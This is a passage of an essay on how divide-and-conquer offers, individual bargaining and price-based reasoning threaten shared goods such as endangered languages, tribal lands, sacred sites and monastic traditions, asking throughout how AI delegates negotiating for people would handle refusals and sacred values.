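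The example of the ten speakers shows why sequential offers are so effective. Suppose the company makes each speaker one offer in turn and collects its 120 as soon as no two speakers are left to talk to each other. If Ada refuses, the company needs all nine of the others. Each of them can then stop the plan by refusing, so the company has to pay them 18, 16 and so on down to 2, which again comes to 90. It would still make a profit of 30, so it would go ahead and leave Ada with nobody to talk to. Knowing this, she accepts a penny. Boris is then in the same position, because the company could buy out the other eight for 72. Everyone accepts a penny, even though nobody has made a mistake. Coordination does not help because no two speakers decide at the same time.

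This reasoning holds only if everyone thinks many steps ahead and believes that the company will carry on after a refusal. If the company could gain only 80, its threat to buy out the other nine for 90 would not be credible, and Ada could safely refuse. The tactic is therefore most dangerous when the buyer has a lot to gain, even if the language is worth more than that gain.

### What people do in the laboratory

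Experiments have tested a case from competition law that resembles the language example. An established seller offers customers money to promise not to buy from a cheaper rival, who needs enough customers to cover the cost of entering the market. A customer who signs helps keep the rival out, so the other customers pay higher prices too. Economists call this naked exclusion because the contract's only purpose is to keep the rival out.

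Landeo and Spier (2008), in *Naked Exclusion*, had people play a game in groups of one seller and two buyers. The seller offered each buyer a payment, and a rival seller stayed out if even one buyer accepted. In some sessions the seller had to offer both buyers the same amount, and in others the offers could differ. Some buyers could exchange non-binding messages before deciding. In other sessions a computer replaced the seller and repeated offers that human sellers had made earlier.

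Sellers often achieved exclusion easily even with equal offers, because buyers who could not talk to each other failed to coordinate on refusing. When buyers could exchange messages, exclusion was less common and sellers offered more generous terms. Sellers who could make different offers to these buyers succeeded more often than sellers who could not, and they more often paid one buyer well and the other little or nothing. Buyers were also more willing to accept offers from a human seller than the same offers from a computer. Landeo and Spier's results thus support Segal's idea that unequal offers can divide a group, but mainly for groups whose members would otherwise have refused together.

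Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, added offers made in sequence. In their experiment, 198 students in Copenhagen each played one version of the game for 20 rounds with changing partners. If both buyers refused, each earned 500 points and the seller earned 50. If either accepted, each buyer earned 165 plus any payment accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus its payments. With exclusion, the seller therefore gained 450 before payments and the buyers lost 670 between them, much as the company gains 120 by ending a language worth 180. The seller could profitably pay one buyer the full 335 she stood to lose, but not both.

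| How the seller made offers | Rounds that ended in exclusion | Average total the seller paid for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both at once | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers at once | 59% | 254 |
| In sequence, with the first offer public | 81% | 248 |
| In sequence, with the first offer secret | 74% | 261 |

The difference between 53% and 59% was not statistically significant, so the freedom to make different offers had little effect by itself. Approaching the buyers in sequence made a clear difference. In theory, the seller should then have paid almost nothing, because the first buyer knows that the seller can always win over the second. Sellers actually offered the first buyer more than 180 on average, and first buyers almost never accepted 35 or less. After a first buyer refused, the second refused too in 49% of rounds when the first offer was public and 57% when it was secret,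 partly because sellers did not always offer the second buyer enough. Both buyers then earned the full 500. Sellers who made different offers to the two buyers at the same time earned 119 on average when they paid one buyer enough to be sure of her, and 183 when they made other offers, which relied on the buyers' distrust of each other.

People in other bargaining experiments turn down small but profitable offers, apparently because they find them unfair. A similar habit may have protected the buyers in Copenhagen. An AI delegate would have taken the small offer if it tried only to get as much as possible for its person and expected everyone else to do the same. People who bargain through such delegates might therefore lose the protection their own indignation gives them. To keep that protection, they would have to tell their delegates that they would rather refuse an insulting offer.

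The kind of communication also matters. In *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), a leader decided whether to take money from one player and share it with another. The two players could defeat the leader only by resisting together, even though one of them stood to gain if the leader won. The players succeeded 15% of the time when they could send only restricted messages and 58% when they could write freely. Writing freely mattered more than having several chances to state intentions. An exchange of prices between delegates would be closer to the restricted messages than to a conversation.

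All these players were strangers who stood to lose only money. Speakers of a language usually know one another and will meet again, so they should find it easier to resist. But a group of hundreds is harder to coordinate than a pair.

### Secret offers

The ranked offers worked because every speaker could see them. Suppose the company instead writes to each speaker privately, and everyone expects the usual offers from 18 down to 0. The company then has a reason to cheat by offering Ada a penny instead of 18. If she still believes that the other nine have received their expected offers and will accept, taking the penny is better for her than staying behind alone. The company can do the same to Boris and Clara. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to expect the ranked offers.

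Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, prove that a seller offering exclusive contracts cannot exclude its rival by paying some buyers in full and the rest nothing. The result holds under either of two common assumptions about a buyer who receives an unexpected offer. The buyer may suppose that the others received the offers everyone expected, or that the seller made them whatever offers suit it best given this one. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that under the first assumption the tactic also fails in other settings, including labour relations and the adoption of network goods.

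Secrecy does not protect a group whose members distrust one another. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer show that buyers who all expect the others to sign may still sign for nothing, whatever they believe about unexpected offers. In the language example, if every speaker expected the language to end, the company would end it for pennies by sending ten private letters. If they all expected it to continue, each would ask for 18, and the company would give up because it would have to buy out nine of them for a total of 162.

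Experiments on secret offers have had mixed results. Landeo and Spier found that secrecy reduced the seller's power to exclude at a profit. But when Boone and colleagues kept simultaneous offers secret in an additional set of sessions, exclusion was about as frequent as before. Keeping the first of two sequential offers secret made no significant difference either. Hiding offers from other people's delegates would therefore be a risky way to protect a language, and would also make it harder for the speakers to learn that someone was trying to buy them out.

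### Loss without a buyer

Companies rarely pay people to give up a language, but cities, schools and employers reward those who use another one. Suppose there is no company, and each of the ten speakers has an opportunity elsewhere that requires giving up the language. The opportunities are worth 19, 17, 15 and so on, down to 1. The speaker with the best opportunity gains 19 by leaving and loses 18, so she leaves. Each departure makes the language worth less to those who remain, so the next speaker gains 17 and loses only 16. Leaving becomes just worthwhile for each of the others in turn, until all ten have left. Together they gain 100 and lose 180. No company planned this or profited from it, and an honest delegate would have advised each speaker to leave.

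In *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003), the mathematicians Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz described a similar process for whole populations. Their model has two languages competing for speakers, and everyone speaks one or the other. Let *x* be the share of people who speak the threatened language and *s* its status, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the social and economic opportunities it offers. The rival language has status 1 − *s*. The share of speakers then changes at the rate

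d*x*/d*t* = *c*[(1 − *x*)*s x*<sup>*a*</sup> − *x*(1 − *s*)(1 − *x*)<sup>*a*</sup>].

The first term in the square brackets covers people who switch to the threatened language, and the second covers those who abandon it. The constant *c* sets the speed of change, and the exponent *a* determines how strongly people respond to the number of speakers. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to the decline of 42 languages, including Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua, and found that *a* averaged about 1.31. Because *a* is greater than 1, a language's attraction shrinks faster than its share of speakers. If the share halves, the attraction falls to about 40% of what it was.

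The share of speakers stays constant when the two terms are equal, which happens when

*x*/(1 − *x*) = [(1 − *s*)/*s*]<sup>1/(*a* − 1)</sup>.

For a language of status 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.5<sup>3.23</sup>, or about 3.7, so *x* is about 3.7/4.7, or 79%. The language grows if more than about 79% of people speak it and dies out if fewer do. With *c* set to 1, a language with 85% of the population gains speakers at a rate of 0.048 and loses them at 0.042. At 70%, it gains them at 0.075 and loses them at 0.087, so it dies out even though most people speak it.

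The exact threshold is very uncertain because it is highly sensitive to the fitted exponents, which had a standard deviation of 0.25. An exponent of 1.56 gives a threshold of 67%, and an exponent of 1.06 gives 99.9%. The model also treats a language's status as fixed, but status can change. Abrams and Strogatz pointed to French in Quebec, where policy had raised it. In Wales, the share of people who spoke Welsh fell from about 44% in 1911 to about 19% in 1991, which is consistent with the model. But the share was still 18% in the 2021 census, after decades of government support for Welsh in schools, broadcasting and public offices. The model is therefore better evidence that decline can feed on itself than that any particular language will die.

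### Speakers of both languages

A more basic problem is that the model has no bilingual speakers. In the ten-speaker example, a person who learns English for work but keeps speaking the old language with the others does them no harm. The physicists Jorge Mira and Ángel Paredes added a bilingual group to the model in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (2005), using Galician and Spanish in north-western Spain as their example. They found that both languages can survive indefinitely if they are similar enough for people to maintain both easily. The result is less encouraging for Quechua, which is not closely related to Spanish as Galician is.

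A language can disappear even when some of its speakers are bilingual. Xavier Castelló, Víctor Eguíluz and Maxi San Miguel (2006) simulated people who influenced their neighbours' choice between two equally prestigious languages and could also become bilingual. One language still took over eventually, because bilingualism was mostly a stage in switching from one language to the other. The models therefore give different long-run results, depending on whether bilingual parents have a reason to pass on both languages.

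In *Words of the World* (2001), the Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan calls languages "hypercollective" goods because they are both public goods and network goods. He measures a language's usefulness by multiplying the share of people who speak it by the share of multilingual people who speak it. For example, if 40% of a region's people speak a language, and so do half of those who know more than one, it scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. People who can learn only one more language tend to choose the one that most raises the combined score of the languages they know. Each person who does so makes that language more attractive to the next, a process de Swaan compares to a stampede.

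His account also shows a weakness in the ten-speaker example. Suppose everyone in a valley of 1,000 people knows the national language and 600 also know the valley's own. A child who learns only the national language can talk to everybody, so learning the valley's language as well wouldn't let her reach anyone new. If each fellow speaker is still worth 2 to her, the value must come from what they can do only in that language, such as sing its songs or speak to one another as their grandparents did. De Swaan recognises the texts and performances available in a language as a good of this sort, which its speakers can preserve only together. Taylor's reasons for valuing a particular language matter more here than the number of people it lets her reach. But a family deciding how to raise one child can hardly be expected to weigh what the other speakers will lose by its decision.

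Languages are already being lost on a large scale. The reference work *Ethnologue* lists just over 7,000 living languages and classes more than 40% of them as endangered. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2022), Lindell Bromham and colleagues analysed 6,511 languages and estimated that, without intervention, the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads and people spent more years at school, but having other languages nearby did not in itself put a language at greater risk.

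This pattern may reflect separate decisions, since roads make it easier to leave for a better opportunity, but it has other possible explanations. Roads also bring in settlers and officials, and for much of the last two centuries many schools punished children for speaking their own language. It's impossible to tell from a correlation between schooling and language endangerment how many families chose to switch languages and how many were made to.

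### The division of Native American land

The United States replaced shared landholdings with individual ones on a large scale under the General Allotment Act of 1887, also known as the Dawes Act. The act authorised the president to divide reservations, which tribes had held in common, into separate plots. A head of family usually received 160 acres, a single adult 80 and a child 40. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years and then give the owner full title. The owner could not sell the plot during that time. The government could also buy any leftover land from the tribe and open it to settlers.

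Many supporters of the act believed private property would make Native Americans prosperous farmers. They also wanted it to end tribal life. President Theodore Roosevelt described allotment in 1901 as "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass". By the time Congress stopped the policy in 1934, Native American holdings had fallen from 138 million acres to 48 million.

The decline resembles the ten speakers' loss only in part, because individual sales explain only some of it. About 60 million of the 90 million acres never had individual owners. Tribes ceded this land or the government declared it surplus. Tribes often agreed under heavy pressure, and sometimes their refusal made no difference. An 1867 treaty promised the Kiowa and Comanche that nobody could take their shared land unless three-quarters of the adult men consented. Congress opened it to settlers without the required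 signatures, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court held that Congress could override the treaty. A collective consent rule like the tribes' would have stopped the company in the language example, but it did not bind the government.

About 27 million acres, or 30% of the total loss, passed out of Native American hands after the government had allotted them to individuals. These losses required separate titles, which let owners sell their plots without asking the tribe. Some owners sold because they needed money, and speculators cheated others. From 1906 the government could end the trust period early for owners it judged "competent", which let them sell their land but also made it taxable. From 1917 it did this on a large scale, often without the owners' consent, and many lost their land because they could not pay the tax. So separate bargaining explains at most 30% of the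 total loss, and free sales must account for a good deal less.

Those sales still had the side effects that Segal describes. A family that sold its 160 acres was paid, however little, but its neighbours received nothing. They might now have a fence across what had been a common pasture, or a settler living among them over whom the tribe had little authority. As more plots changed hands, a tribe's territory came to resemble a chequerboard, and keeping one of the remaining plots was worth less than before.

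Allotment also created the opposite problem for plots that stayed in trust. When an owner died without a will, the heirs inherited shares of the whole plot, and the shares shrank with every generation. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot in the Dakotas worth $8,000. It had 439 owners, and the one with the smallest share was entitled to a cent of rent every 177 years.

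## Sacred places and the refusal to name a price

Each speaker in the ten-speaker example had a price for giving up the language, and nobody's price was above 18. Many people who hold a place sacred refuse to name any price for it. This refusal is separate from collective ownership, though the two are easy to confuse because sacred places usually belong to a community. A widow may turn down every offer for her wedding ring even though she alone owns it, and a town may sell the stadium that belongs to all its residents to the highest bidder.

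The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred if a moral community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods, especially money. The value need not be religious, so the widow's loyalty to her husband can be sacred in this sense. An AI delegate can protect her ring by refusing every offer, without working out what the ring is worth to her.

A sacred mountain is harder to protect because it usually has both properties. One believer's refusal will not save it if the other believers can sell it without her. If a mining company already owns the mountain, nobody needs to ask the believers.

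### When a refusal counts

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, distinguishes three ways the law can protect something. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the widow's ring needs her consent and must pay the price she sets. Under a liability rule, someone can take a thing without the owner's consent and pay what a court thinks fair, as a government does when it takes a house to build a road. The law can also forbid a sale even if the owner is willing, as it does with votes.

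A delegate's refusal is binding only under a property rule. Under a liability rule, the owner can dispute the compensation but can't stop the taking, and people with no legal right have to pay to be left alone. Suppose 10,000 believers would each refuse a billion dollars for a mountain, but each could find only $500 to save it. No company could afford to buy the mountain if they owned it. But if they don't own it, a company that expects to make $6 million from a mine can outbid their combined $5 million. The gap between what they would demand and what they could pay has no limit, so the outcome depends on who holds the right at the start.

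### The Black Hills

The Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux, who hold them sacred. Like the treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche, it required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men before anyone could take the land. After prospectors found gold, American officials got signatures from about one man in ten, and Congress took the hills anyway in 1877.

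In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus simple interest of 5% a year. A century of interest adds $85.5 million, for a total of a little over $100 million. The court could give the Sioux only money, but they wanted the land.

Nauman (2025) reports in *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* that the Oglala and six other Sioux bands have never taken the award. The Interior Department invested it for them, and people now guess, unofficially, that the fund is worth over $1 billion. When a CNN reporter asked the department for the accounts, the Oglala president, Frank Star Comes Out, urged it to refuse.

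Many Sioux think that accepting the award would amount to selling the hills, but they do not object to money as such. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley proposed to return 1.3 million acres of federal land and let the Sioux keep the award as compensation for a century of lost use, rather than as payment for the land. Sioux leaders supported the bill, which never passed.

The Sioux also give up less by refusing than it might appear, because the fund keeps growing and the offer does not lapse. Still, people who could use the money today go without it. A fund of $1 billion would give $10,000 each to 100,000 people, and some Sioux reservations are among the poorest places in the United States.

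Some members disagree with the refusal. In 2009, 19 members of eight Sioux tribes sued to have the money distributed, but a federal court dismissed the case in 2011 (Red Lodge, 2011, *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed*), and the tribal governments' refusal stood. These members would have accepted the payment, and so would AI delegates acting for them. They treated the hills as collective but not beyond price, while a Sioux family that would never take the money regards the hills as both collective and beyond price.

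### A sum for spiritual loss

Australian law replaces the refusal to name a price with a liability rule. Native title is the set of land rights that Aboriginal people hold under their own laws and customs and that Australian courts recognise. A government that damages those rights owes compensation, which can cover spiritual as well as economic loss.

The leading case came from Timber Creek, a small town in the Northern Territory. The High Court of Australia's summary of its judgment, *Northern Territory of Australia v Mr A. Griffiths (Deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), describes 53 acts by which the territory had impaired or extinguished the native title of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples. The court set their economic loss at half what the land would be worth to an ordinary owner, because their rights did not let them keep others out. It also upheld the trial judge's award of A$1.3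 million for cultural loss.

To reach the second figure, judges first establish the people's spiritual relationship with their land and then translate the hurt into money, for which there is no formula. The High Court called the result a "social judgment" about what the Australian community would consider fair for what had been done. Nobody asked the claimants for their minimum price, and the judge's task was closer to that of Sagoff's jurors than to adding up what people would pay.

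The award went to the group because the group had held the rights. McLeish (2019) explains in *Compensation awarded in Timber Creek in Australian first* that the title belonged to five estate groups. A member therefore had no plot of her own for which the government could pay her. This reason is about ownership and does not require a spiritual loss beyond what the members suffered, and much of the evidence for that loss consisted of individual people describing their grief.

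The judges did find the land hard to divide. The High Court compared the damage to holes punched in a painting, which spoil more than the parts they remove. Valuing the fifty-three acts separately would therefore have missed part of the harm. But a painting can have one owner or several, so the comparison supports valuing the land as a whole without establishing who should bargain over it.

In May 2026, Justice Burley (2026) applied the same method to a much larger loss in *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)*. The mining company Fortescue has dug iron ore on Yindjibarndi land in Western Australia since 2012, with the state's approval but without the Yindjibarndi's agreement. Its mines and their infrastructure cover 135 square kilometres and have completely destroyed 124 heritage sites. The Yindjibarndi believe that the land is sentient and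 that their ancestors' spirits live there. One witness said that for him the mine was like a death.

The corporation that holds the title on trust for the Yindjibarndi asked for A$1 billion for cultural loss. The state thought A$5 million to A$10 million would be right, and the judge, Burley, awarded A$150 million. Burley put the economic loss at A$136,757 before interest, based on the value of the land without the ore (Burton, 2026, *Australian Indigenous group appeals compensation ruling over Fortescue’s mining impact*). The award for cultural loss was about 1,100 times as large.

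Burley compared the claim with Griffiths and with another ruling from 2026, about the McArthur River mine in the Northern Territory.

| Case | Land in the claim | Cultural loss | Per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths | 1.27 km² | A$1.3 million | A$1.02 million |
| McArthur River | 130.7 km² | A$60 million | A$0.46 million |
| Yindjibarndi | 563 km² | A$150 million | A$0.27 million |

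At the Timber Creek rate, the Yindjibarndi would have received A$576 million, which Burley rejected as excessive. He treated earlier awards as a rough check at most. The circumstances of the cases also differed. Mining had left most of the 563 square kilometres untouched, and the McArthur River judge deducted A$6 million because the claimants had an agreement with the mine's owner. An AI delegate looking for a going rate would learn very little from three awards that differ this much.

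The figure may still change. The Yindjibarndi voted unanimously in July to appeal, and the state also appealed to get the law clarified, according to Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026). Fortescue followed in September (McNamara, 2026, *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling*).

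The Yindjibarndi were open to some agreements. Their corporation argued that mining companies in the region commonly pay the traditional owners a royalty of about 0.5%, and that Fortescue had refused to pay one. An anthropologist testified that under Yindjibarndi law a stranger must ask permission to enter the land, and that the elders thought Fortescue had broken that law by taking the land without sharing the royalties. So a royalty could have been an acceptable way of sharing, even if the Yindjibarndi would not have sold the land for any sum.

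A splinter group also disagreed with the corporation about whether to make a deal with Fortescue. The corporation asked for compensation for this division, but Burley found no legal basis for awarding it and did not accept that Fortescue's conduct had caused the division. If the ruling stands, a community will find it hard to recover anything under native title law for a split caused by a buyer dealing with one faction.

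### Oak Flat and the freedom to worship

The Apaches who worship at Oak Flat, in Arizona, had neither a property rule nor a liability rule to rely on, because the federal government owned the land. According to a court order in *Lopez v. U.S.* (2026), Congress authorised the exchange of 2,422 acres, including the ceremonial ground, for land owned by the mining company Resolution Copper in 2014. One of the world's largest copper deposits lies underneath. Mining it may leave a crater 1,000 feet deep and nearly two miles wide.

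Apache Stronghold, a non-profit, sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which restricts the federal government's power to "substantially burden" a person's exercise of religion. Everyone agreed that the mine would end worship at the site for good. The judges had to decide whether that counted as a substantial burden under the Act.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Apache Stronghold v. United States* (2024), a narrow majority decided that it did not. They relied on *Lyng*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a road through a forest sacred to several Californian tribes. They read it to mean that the government's use of its own land burdens religion only if it coerces believers to act against their faith, discriminates against them, penalises them or denies them rights that other citizens have. On this test, a fine for praying at Oak Flat would be a burden but turning the site into a crater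 is not, even though the crater would prevent prayer there more effectively than a fine.

The majority's rule rests on a serious argument from *Lyng*, where the Supreme Court reasoned that a government could not function if it had to satisfy every citizen's religious needs. If any sincere believer could veto the use of public land, one person could stop any road or reservoir there. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025), dissenting when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Apache Stronghold v. United States*, suggested that his colleagues would have been more interested if the government had been planning to demolish a historic cathedral. The objection to vetoes also leaves room for a middle course, in which the government may destroy a sacred site only if it has a strong enough reason and no less harmful alternative. The 1993 act provides for that test, but only once a court has found a substantial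 burden.

The government transferred the title to Oak Flat to Resolution Copper on 13 March 2026, after a Ninth Circuit panel declined to block the exchange. The judges acknowledged "grave harms" to Native religious practice but deferred to Congress's choice, according to Eos' *Supreme Court rejects tribal appeal to halt planned copper mine*. A few days later the Supreme Court rejected an emergency appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Denies Bid to Stop Copper Mine Land Transfer* (2026) reports. On 29 September the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider the March decision. The opponents intended to continue in court, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer* (2026).

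No one ever needed the Apaches' agreement, so AI delegates would have had nothing to refuse, whether each Apache had one or all of them shared one. The courts' reasoning also didn't depend on whether the worship was individual or shared, so someone who prayed at Oak Flat alone would have lost for the same reason.

### Offers that make opposition worse

Tetlock calls an exchange of something sacred for money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred things a tragic one. He and several colleagues tested reactions to both in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. In another version, he had to choose between two sick boys. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he thought about it for a long time.

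People admired the administrator more for taking his time when he had to choose between two boys, but they thought worse of him for hesitating between a boy and money, even if he then saved the boy. This is a problem for an AI delegate that learns its person's preferences by proposing trade-offs. The widow may be offended if it asks what would make her sell the ring. A delegate that compared each offer with a secret threshold before declining would also be doing what these participants condemned.

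Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues applied the idea to a real conflict in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007). They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Nearly half the settlers said Jews should never give up any of the land, whatever the benefit, and more than four-fifths of the refugees felt the same way about their right to return to their former homes.

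The researchers randomly gave each person one of three hypothetical peace deals. The first required a compromise over something sacred, such as land or the right of return. The second required the same compromise but added money or another material benefit. In the third, there was no added material benefit, but the other side also gave up something it held sacred. People who treated the issue as sacred reacted with more anger and more support for violence to the second deal than to the first, and with less to the third. Those who did not treat it as sacred softened when the material benefit was added, as an economist would expect.

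The third deal had practical as well as symbolic value for Israel, which would benefit if Palestinians gave up the right of return. But a practical gain cannot fully explain the response, because the second deal offered one too and made people angrier. Atran and Robert Axelrod heard similar responses when they interviewed political leaders. A senior Hamas official rejected a deal without the right of return and grew angry when they added American aid. He was more receptive to the idea of an Israeli apology, though he said it would be only a beginning.

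*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, later found the same pattern in a survey of 1,997 Iranians. Among the minority who regarded nuclear energy as sacred, both offers of economic rewards and threats of economic punishment increased disapproval of a deal. The effect did not appear for nuclear weapons, so it may depend considerably on the issue.

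Money can also harden opposition when nothing sacred is at stake. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility in their community, and 50.8% said yes (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). When they added yearly compensation of thousands of dollars per person, only 24.6% did. They then raised the offer to everyone who had turned it down, and one person switched. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had driven out a sense of civic duty. A delegate that saw only the later answers would infer that its person would demand a very high price to accept the facility, when she might have accepted it without payment.

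### Whether refusals bend

Some researchers think that many supposedly sacred values are bargaining postures. A negotiator who convinces the other side that a matter is sacred has a good excuse for not giving way, and the other side may then offer more. Max Bazerman, Ann Tenbrunsel and Kimberly Wade-Benzoni call these values "pseudo-sacred" if people would trade them under the right conditions.

There is good evidence that people who call a value absolute do not always treat it that way. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), found that people who had ruled out any trade-off often changed their minds when asked to think of counterexamples. They were also more willing to accept harm to the thing they valued if the harm was small or unlikely. For example, someone who says that no forest should ever be cut down may not have considered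 felling a single tree to let an ambulance through.

Willingness to compromise on a sacred issue can also depend on the alternatives to a deal. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (2009), Tenbrunsel and colleagues had people negotiate over issues that some of them held sacred. Where an issue was held sacred, pairs reached deadlock more often and had worse joint outcomes, but only if they had a good alternative to making a deal. With poor alternatives, they compromised much like everyone else. Perhaps the value was never sacred, but it is hard to tell, because people with no good options may give up something that is. A starving man who sells his wedding ring may have been sincere when he refused to sell it before.

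The posturing explanation fits some of the evidence badly. People who answer a survey anonymously have no opponent to deceive, although they may answer as they would like their side to be seen. The experiment in *The price of your soul* (Berns et al., 2012) removed even that motive by offering participants real money, up to $100, to sign statements that contradicted their own beliefs. When participants considered the beliefs they would not sell, their brains were more active in areas associated with following rules than in those associated with weighing costs and benefits. But $100 is a small sum, and the experiment did not test whether they would have sold those beliefs for much more.

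The Black Hills offer is far larger and has stood since 1980. The Sioux have not named a figure since then, which suggests that their refusal is not a tactic to get more money. It may still be partly a tactic to get land, which they say they want. People can sincerely refuse money and still be open to negotiating over something else, like the settlers and refugees who softened when the other side gave up something sacred.

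### What a delegate that thinks in prices would misread

Suppose a company wants to mine a mountain that 1,000 people own jointly and many of them hold sacred. Its agent asks each owner's AI delegate for a minimum price. Nine hundred owners would accept $20,000 each, or $18 million in total, and the other hundred refuse to sell. If the software needs a number from everyone, somebody has to make one up for the hundred who refused, and that number can decide what happens to the mountain. At $1 million each, the total is $118 million, and the company gives up. At $100,000 each, it is $28 million, and the company may go ahead.

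Leaving the refusals as they are avoids inventing a number, but it lets a single owner block any sale, much as the judges in *Lyng* feared that one believer could block any road. Perhaps one owner should have that power over a sacred mountain, or perhaps blocking a sale should take a quarter of the owners. The right threshold is a question about the group's rules, and it can't be worked out from what each member would accept.

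The company's agent could also mistake the refusals for an opening position and keep raising its bid, which might anger reluctant owners. Other terms might help more, such as asking permission before surveying, apologising for earlier damage or giving up a claim. If the delegates have learned to value every term by what their people would pay for it, they may value an apology at close to nothing and never ask for one.

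Court awards are another poor guide to what people would accept. The Yindjibarndi number about 1,000, so their A$150 million comes to about A$150,000 each. That figure is a judgment about harm already done, and a company's agent would be wrong to treat it as the price of permission to do such harm. The Sioux have faced the same confusion since 1980, because they would have to accept a court's valuation of the Black Hills to receive the money awarded for them.

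A delegate could avoid most of these mistakes if it could record a refusal, leave it out of any total and pass on terms other than money. It would then serve the widow well, and also a Sioux family that refuses the award, as long as the decision was the family's to make. But delegates for the 19 members who sued would report, just as accurately, that those members wanted to be paid. The fund is still untouched because the tribal governments decided for everyone.

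## The continuity of a tradition and members who are not alive to bargain

The Sioux disagree among themselves about taking the money for the Black Hills. When every living member of a community wants a sale, it is harder to say what could be wrong with it. Imagine a monastic order, founded 700 years ago, whose last 20 monks live in one monastery. A hotel company offers them $40 million if they dissolve the order and admit no more novices. Each monk may give $2 million to any cause he likes. They discuss the offer for a year, without anyone being pressured, and then each monk tells his AI delegate to accept.

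The monks faced none of the tactics that led the ten speakers to lose their language. They decided together, and each believes the money will do more good than the order would. Anyone who still objects has to appeal to something besides the wishes of these 20 men.

One possibility is to appeal to the order's other members. If two monks a year have joined since its foundation, about 1,400 have belonged to it, and many of them worked for a community that they expected to outlive them. More may join if it survives. The argument from time has four steps:

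1. A tradition belongs to a community that includes dead and future members as well as living ones.
2. An AI delegate represents one living person.
3. So the delegates of all the living members together still leave out part of the community.
4. So they have no authority to end the tradition, even if they all agree.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs more support, because living people often act for those who can't. An executor carries out a dead woman's will, and a couple may save for children they don't have yet. Perhaps the 20 monks can speak for the rest of the order too.

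### Burke's partnership of generations

The politician Edmund Burke gave the most famous version of the argument in 1790, when he attacked the French revolutionaries for remaking their state from scratch (*Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2*). He called society a partnership between the living, the dead and people not yet born, because its aims, such as science, art and virtue, take many generations to pursue. He described the living as only "temporary possessors and life-renters" and compared them to the holder of an entailed estate, who could live on and farm the family's land but was supposed to pass it on to the next heir.

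The comparison explains why unanimous consent might not be enough. A tenant for life cannot sell the land outright, and neither can an agent acting for him. If the monks have only a lifetime's use of the order, they have no authority to dispose of it, even if all 20 accept an offer.

But an entail restricts an heir because a legal deed imposes the restriction and courts enforce it, and Burke has to show that something similar restricts a whole society. Even real entails were weaker than the comparison suggests, because English lawyers had found a way to break them by the end of the fifteenth century. Thomas Paine replied to Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791) that every generation must be as free to act for itself as the ones before it.

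The Franciscans had faced the same question centuries earlier, and their case shows that an order can deny a veto even to a founder it reveres. Francis of Assisi left a testament telling his friars not to seek privileges from the pope or add interpretations to their rule. In 1230 Pope Gregory IX decided that the testament did not bind them, partly because Francis had no authority over a successor who was his equal.

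Burke also had a more practical argument, which does not depend on any claim of the dead. If each generation changes its institutions whenever it likes, nobody can plan far ahead, and parents cannot tell what education will be useful to their children. A monk has little reason to plant oaks for a roof that will need replacing in 150 years if his successors are likely to sell the building. This gives living people a reason to make their institutions hard to dissolve, but not impossible. Burke allowed that lesser partnerships, such as a trade in pepper or coffee, may end whenever the partners wish. A monastic order falls somewhere between a coffee business and a state, so it is not obvious whether he would let its members dissolve it at will.

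### What living members want for their successors

Living members may care about the future without having any obligation to it. In "The Normativity of Tradition", excerpted in God and the Good Life's *Scheffler*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks why anyone should do something because a tradition calls for it. The mere fact that people did it before is not a reason, because then we would have a reason to repeat everything anyone has ever done. If the real reason is some value that the tradition embodies, such as charity, people could apparently act on that value without the tradition.

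Scheffler answers that traditions provide other kinds of reasons. They store experience that no one could gather in a single lifetime, and keeping one up can be an act of loyalty to the people who kept it before. They also give people a place in time. A man who says his great-grandmother's prayer and expects his grandchildren to say it is both heir and custodian in what Scheffler calls a "custodial chain", and he could not get that from a routine he invented himself.

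All of these benefit living people, so a value individualist can accept them. But some depend on what happens after those people die. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines learning that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after one's own peaceful death. He thinks many people would then see little point in projects such as looking for a cure for cancer, even though they would live as long as before. According to the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures*, he traces much of our concern for future generations to a conservative disposition to preserve what we already value.

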